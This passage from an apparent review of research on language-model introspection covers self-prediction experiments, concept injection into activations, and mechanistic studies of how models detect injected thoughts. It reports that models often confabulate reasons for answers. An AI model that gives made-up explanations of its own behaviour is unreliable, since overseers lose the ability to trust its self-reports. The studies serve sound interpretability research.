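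The objection is weaker for a task that used only text. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict whether removing a hint would change Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question, and what the new answer would be. Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Neither model received activations, so Qwen had no advantage in reading them. But Qwen could still have simulated how it would answer without the hint.

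Some of the same researchers found that such predictions can follow a model's behaviour even when its training examples don't. In *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), the training examples described how Qwen3 8B had responded to hints *before* training. Training then changed some of those responses, which made the examples for them out of date. When the old and new behaviour called for different predictions, the trained model's prediction matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figures were 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals.

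The effect depended on a penalty that limited how far the model's behaviour drifted during training. Without the penalty, the model described its old behaviour better than its current behaviour. With it, Qwen's predictions followed its own behaviour even when all the training examples described Llama's, although the predictions were then less accurate. A model that had only memorised its examples would have described Llama or its own earlier self. The result is hard to explain by stored answers but easy to explain by simulation, because a model that works out its answer afresh will get its current answer.

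*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of behaviours. An automated investigator looked for odd responses to real prompts, edited the prompts and measured what changed. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

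The researchers then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Training improved their predictions, even on new kinds of prompt. But when Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. The trained models also did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation. They had become better at judging what affects a model, but showed no sign of having information that an outsider lacked.

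*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise found that models don't consistently explain their own behaviour better than other models do. Qwen sometimes explained Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although one other pair of models showed a self-explanation advantage on one task.

The studies may disagree because a model can simulate some of its answers but not others. Li and colleagues asked about single-letter answers, which a model can work out before it replies. Karvonen and colleagues asked about features of long responses, which a model can't work out in advance, and Binder and colleagues' models also failed on long answers. But this doesn't explain why Binder and colleagues found no advantage on hints even with short answers.

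### Where choices and reports meet

The hidden-weight experiment left open whether an accurate report comes from the same source as the choices it describes. Atkinson and colleagues took up this question with open models, so that they could examine the models' internals. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to make good choices before it could report its weights, so they could compare an early version that reported badly with a later one that reported accurately.

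Accurate reporting also varied with model size. Models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices, which the researchers can't fully explain.

To find which layers held the preferences, the researchers undid training's changes to the model a few layers at a time. In this 64-layer model, the later version, which reported its preferences accurately, depended on layers five or six places earlier than the version that didn't. The researchers suspect that the model puts preferences into words at a certain depth, using only what earlier layers have computed. If so, a preference stored in a later layer could still affect the model's choice, but the model couldn't use it in its report. The order of the layers limits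 explanations in a similar way.

They tested this on a model with 40 layers, which reported poorly when training could change all of them. Its reports became much more accurate when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but scored zero or below when training could change only later layers. The location of a preference therefore seems to affect whether a model can report it, although the researchers don't know why preferences moved to earlier layers in the larger model.

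They also let the large model reason in writing before it replied, although it had not done so in training. Its reports were then fairly accurate throughout training, without the early slump. One possible reason is that it could try out choices in text and infer its weights from them, as an outsider would.

The researchers then looked for a sign of grounding that wouldn't require checking whether a report was true. They took the early and late versions of the model and trained a small add-on to each for the same new character. This gave 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. For every part of an add-on, they estimated how much it mattered for choosing and how much for reporting. If $c$ is the list of scores for choosing and $r$ the list for reporting, the overlap between them is

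$$\text{overlap} = \frac{c \cdot r}{\lVert c \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

The overlap between the two patterns, which is the similarity mentioned earlier, averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 0 means the patterns are unrelated. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in inaccurate ones.

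These scores are estimates, so the researchers also tested the overlap directly. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the add-on's effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their work on hints. They copied activations from one prompt to another at many places in the model. This changed the model's answer and its explanation at largely the same places, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty, whose explanations didn't follow its current behaviour.

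These results count against one version of the stored-knowledge objection. If training had taught a model what to say about Macbeth separately from what to choose for him, different parts of the model should matter for each task, as they did in the inaccurate reporters. But a model could use the same stored preferences for both tasks without observing itself choose. The overlap is evidence that choices and reports share a cause, but not that the model monitors its decisions. In this experiment, the conversation contained no earlier decision for the model to look back on.

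All the accurate reporters in this comparison were built on the late version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on the early version, so some other difference between the versions could have affected the overlap. The researchers also compared 100 characters within the early version, which reported their weights with varying accuracy. Overlap was higher for characters it reported more accurately, but the correlation was only about 0.20, and the low end of its margin of error was just above zero.

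A repeat with Google's Gemma 4 supported only part of the account. A 31-billion-parameter model that reported accurately also held its preferences in earlier layers, but there was no delay between learning to choose and learning to report. Each preference in these experiments was five numbers the researchers had chosen, and training changed only small additions to the models. Nobody knows whether the same sign would appear for a preference that a model acquired in ordinary training, or for the reasons behind a single answer.

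The measure also separates groups better than it separates individual models. Some accurate reporters had low overlap. The researchers suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", meaning that its reports are true but don't come from the process they describe.

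## Noticing a change made inside the model

A preference instilled by training persists across conversations, so an accurate report of it doesn't show that the model can detect what is happening inside it at a given moment. To test whether it can, a researcher has to change the activations in a known way without changing the text. Lindsey did this with Anthropic's Claude models by concept injection, which adds the activation pattern for a known concept to the model's activations as it runs.

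### How concept injection works

Injecting the concept of bread takes four steps:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. This leaves a pattern $v$ that is specific to bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. Then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
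4. While the model processes the question and replies, add the pattern to its activations at the same layer.

If $h_t^{(l)}$ again stands for the activations at position $t$ after layer $l$, the last step is

$$h_t^{(l)} \rightarrow h_t^{(l)} + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. If it is too high, the model's replies become incoherent.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. In one success, the injected pattern came from text in capital letters. Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting at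 the very start of its reply, so it hadn't inferred the thought from its own earlier words.

Injecting the same patterns didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which is evidence against the injections simply making the model more likely to say yes. Lindsey also tested whether the model claims to detect a thought so that it can go on to talk about an injected concept such as bread. Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that if it detected nothing, it could talk about a concept of its choice, and the detection rate was still 18%.

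However, the result depends on the question. When the prompt didn't explain injections and only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

Lindsey stresses that models usually fail, that the mechanism may be shallow and specialised, and that injections are unlike anything that happens in training or use. Models also add details that nobody can check and that may be made up, such as describing the injected thought as "overly intense". The experiments don't address whether models have subjective experience.

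### A word put in the model's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model about an answer it has given. Lindsey asked Claude which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote part of Claude's reply for it (called prefilling), using a random word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked Claude whether it had said that word on purpose or by accident.

Claude usually said the word was an accident. It could have worked this out from the text, because "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey then repeated the experiment, this time injecting the bread pattern at positions before the prefilled word. The text hadn't changed, but Claude was now more likely to claim the word as its own, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

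The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. It didn't appear when Lindsey injected the pattern during the later question, so the model's judgment depended on activations from before the answer. Injection worked best at a layer just over halfway through the model, and had no effect at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that models use different mechanisms for the two tasks.

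This shows that a model can use earlier activations when it answers a question about something it has apparently said. Claude hadn't chosen the word, but it seems to have concluded that it had because the word matched its earlier activations. This resembles an illusory TOT. Claude based its judgment about whether it meant the word on its activations, but it confabulated the reason it gave.

### Detecting without naming

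Lindsey's measure required a model both to detect an injection and to name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured detection and naming separately. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, at many layers and strengths.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with an injection | 61,575 | 26,272 |
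| Detection, lowest to highest layer rate | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Correct naming, lowest to highest layer rate | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The detection rates leave out incoherent replies. In Qwen, the detection rate was highest when the researchers injected at layer 30, and the naming rate was highest when they injected at layer 70.

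Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and in 3,542 of these cases it said "apple". Its other wrong guesses were also more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. "Apple" seems to be a default for Qwen, which gives it a 97% probability when asked simply to name a word. Llama gives it 0.01%, so Llama's tendency to say "apple" during injections remains unexplained.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that if models could sense which concept had been injected, their wrong guesses would be related to it. Their scoring weakens this argument. The grader marked a guess wrong only if it was clearly unrelated to the concept, so "hamburger" would pass for "food" and near misses were excluded from the wrong guesses. The stronger evidence is that the models named so few concepts correctly even under this generous rule.

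Three further experiments tested whether detection and naming can vary separately:

- **Priming.** The researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread". This raised Qwen's correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection by up to 11.4. Without an injection, neither model reported one, even though a stray "Bread" was visible in the conversation.
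- **Stopping early.** When the researchers ended the injection before Qwen began its reply, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.
- **Timing.** Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply. Correct ones came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35. Whether it had detected anything was often clear from the first word.

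These results suggest that Qwen first detects that something is odd and then names it by other means. An injection that continues long enough may push the right word into the reply, as in Lindsey's hypothetical model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love". The second experiment only partly supports this. Mentions fell clearly for injections at layer 50 and above, but not at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers with the best evidence for detection.

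Those layers stand out because of a control in which the researchers injected concepts into the model while it read a transcript of the injection conversation and judged whether a different model, the one in the transcript, had received an injected thought. The model had no evidence about the other model, but at many layers it said yes about as often as when asked about itself. Where this happened, its reports about itself are poor evidence of introspection.

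Qwen reported injections more often about itself at layers 20 to 35, but even there it was unusually likely to agree with strange claims. With an injection at layer 30, it said in 29% of replies that it could feel its hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to agree doesn't explain all of its reports.

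In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap between the model's reports about itself and about the other model as evidence of direct access. But the prompt about the other model included a transcript and was much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, its reports at the early layers fell to about the same low level. When they asked about another model in a short prompt, "yes" answers became much more common, though often still less common than when they asked the model about itself. They now say that some of the gap supports direct access, but they are less confident in that conclusion because the results depend so heavily on the prompt.

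They still conclude that detection is content-agnostic: the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people get a real signal that something has happened but invent their account of what it was.

### An alarm for anything unusual?

Singh and colleagues question whether models detect injections or only detect that something is unusual. They also examine a different test of introspection. Researchers give a model sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then ask it to label new sentences. In one study, the sentences described ethical or unethical actions, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". The models did well, which seemed to show that they could read their own activations.

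But the labels also correlated with the meaning of the sentences. When Singh and colleagues removed this correlation by making new labels from the activations, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. In another study, the labels described how strongly a model's activations favoured a fact it had learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt, such as Rome being the capital. A simple classifier given only the two names, before any layer had processed them, predicted one set of Gemma 3 27B's labels correctly 55% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma itself. These results show that the tasks could be done without the models' activations, but not that the models ignored them.

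Injection experiments avoid this problem because the text is the same in both conditions. However, every trial with an injection is also unusual, so a model could pass by detecting only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they made no injection and instead began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and couldn't stop thinking about it.

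Gemma, when it could answer only "injected" or "not injected", reported an injection in 11% of trials with a real one and 48% of trials with a gaslight prompt. This comparison is a little unfair, since "injected" is an understandable answer from a model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about rivers. The researchers also ran a version with a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

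| What the researchers did | Said "nothing" | Said "injection" | Said "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added a gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama often detected that something had happened after an injection, but it attributed this to the prompt almost as often as to the injection. Singh and colleagues count this as a failure and conclude that success in Lindsey's test may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. Still, Llama reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after a gaslight prompt, although it performed near chance with another wording.

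Llama's answers to the gaslight prompts are also puzzling, because it usually said that nothing had happened even though the manipulation was visible in the prompt. A model that misses this may not have understood the task, so its failure is weak evidence about its access to its activations. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models, and they don't claim that models lack introspection. Even a model that passed their test wouldn't have met their second-order condition.

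### What happens between the injection and the report

Later studies examined what the models are responding to. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, a general push towards "yes" explains all of the apparent detection. At one setting, an injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 points when the question was about injected thoughts, and by 3.22 when the correct answer was plainly "no", as with whether people can breathe underwater. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in small open models but notes that it may not arise in larger ones such as Claude Opus 4.

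However, Llama 3.1 8B did much better on tasks where answering "yes" could not help it. It could tell which of ten sentences had received an injection with up to 88% accuracy, and which of two injections was stronger with up to 83%. Both abilities disappeared with injections at later layers. The small model had usable information about the injection that the yes-or-no question did not reveal.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced how detection works in Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They found features they call gates, which make "no" the default answer. A very large number of other features each respond to a particular kind of change. An injection activates some of these, and together they suppress the gates. This resembles the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which a familiar name suppresses a default refusal.

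When the researchers returned the gates to their usual activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. To test naming, they started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, so it only had to name the concept. The same change to the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming therefore relies largely on other parts of the model, as Lederman and Mahowald's results had suggested.

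Training has a large effect on these reports. Before Gemma was trained to act as an assistant, it reported detecting a thought in 42% of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. In another model, OLMo, reports became informative only after training on comparisons of better and worse answers. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's learned tendency to refuse requests, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect a tendency not to report detections. Among other hints, one of their prompts described an injected thought as being on the tip of the model's tongue. This prompt led to fewer detections and more false alarms than the standard prompt.

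In most of these experiments, the injection was still present when the model read the question. But a model that explains an earlier answer has to use what remains from before. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this situation by injecting a concept only during the first exchange of a conversation and removing it before they asked about it. Any trace of the concept had to come from the stored activations of the earlier text.

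With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would say yes from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document explaining how models can use earlier activations, and the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. They also calculated, for each layer, what the model would have answered if that layer had been its last. The signal for "yes" was strongest a few layers before the end and then dropped sharply, so the model had computed information that its answer didn't reflect.

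The right prompt is hard to predict. The same document lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%. Qwen did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had changed the model through training, so it apparently couldn't tell how they had changed it. This fits Singh and colleagues' view that models detect something less specific than an injection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked Qwen to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. Under the best of 24 prompts, the model's activations near the last layer favoured the right number for "programming" nearly every time and for "death" 89% of the time, but never for "cats" or "bread". This seems to contradict the claim that models can't read what the researchers injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of a concept can persist and affect an answer without the model recognising them as an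 injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Identification was best under a prompt where detection was at chance, which is further evidence that a model can identify a concept without detecting that it was injected.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models which of ten words had received an injection, with "none" as another option. Gemma 3 12B chose the right word in 66% of trials on average, though the researchers had selected concepts that were easy to locate. They found separate groups of attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier positions) for reporting whether there was an injection and for reporting where. When they gave the two groups activations from injections at different words, the model usually named the word that matched the second group's activations.

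Unlike Singh and colleagues, Zou and colleagues argue that noticing an anomaly is a form of introspective access if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't simply translate it into words. By that standard, a model doesn't need to know that an injection caused the change. Zou and colleagues' results also count against the simplest version of Singh and colleagues' alarm, which goes off whenever activations become large enough, because random patterns of the same size produced almost no correct answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found almost no response to random patterns, and Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a higher strength. The models seem to respond to meaningful patterns that are out of place, though this doesn't show that they represent those patterns as their own thoughts.

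### How far the likeness to a TOT goes

Like TOTs, Qwen's reports of injected thoughts combine a partly reliable signal that something is there with details that are often wrong. Qwen detected many more injections than it could name, and usually said "apple" when it couldn't identify the thought. Huebert and colleagues' participants likewise often gave a wrong first letter during a TOT and believed it was right. In both cases, the invented detail makes the report sound more informed than it is, and a researcher can change the signal and the detail separately.

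People often have tip-of-the-tongue states for answers that don't exist, whereas the assistant models in these experiments rarely reported an injection that hadn't happened. But the models also missed most injections, as we would expect if they had learned to say no unless the evidence was strong. Their low rate of false reports therefore doesn't mean that they monitor themselves better than people do.

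The targets are even less alike. Unlike a person in a TOT, the model isn't searching for the injected concept, and the researcher has made that concept unusually active. Gemma could often name the concept when given the start of a reply, so its silence was not a failure to retrieve a word. The model is also reporting a disturbance that the researcher caused, not what its memory contains.

The greatest difference between noticing an injected concept and explaining an answer is that the injection is an artificial disturbance. If a researcher injects the concept of an astrolabe while a model is answering a question about bread, and the model notices, its report can't be only a reconstruction from the text. But the astrolabe was not a reason for the model's answer. If the question had been about navigation, activations representing an astrolabe would have fitted the context, and a mechanism that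 detects things out of place might have missed them even if they had helped determine the answer.
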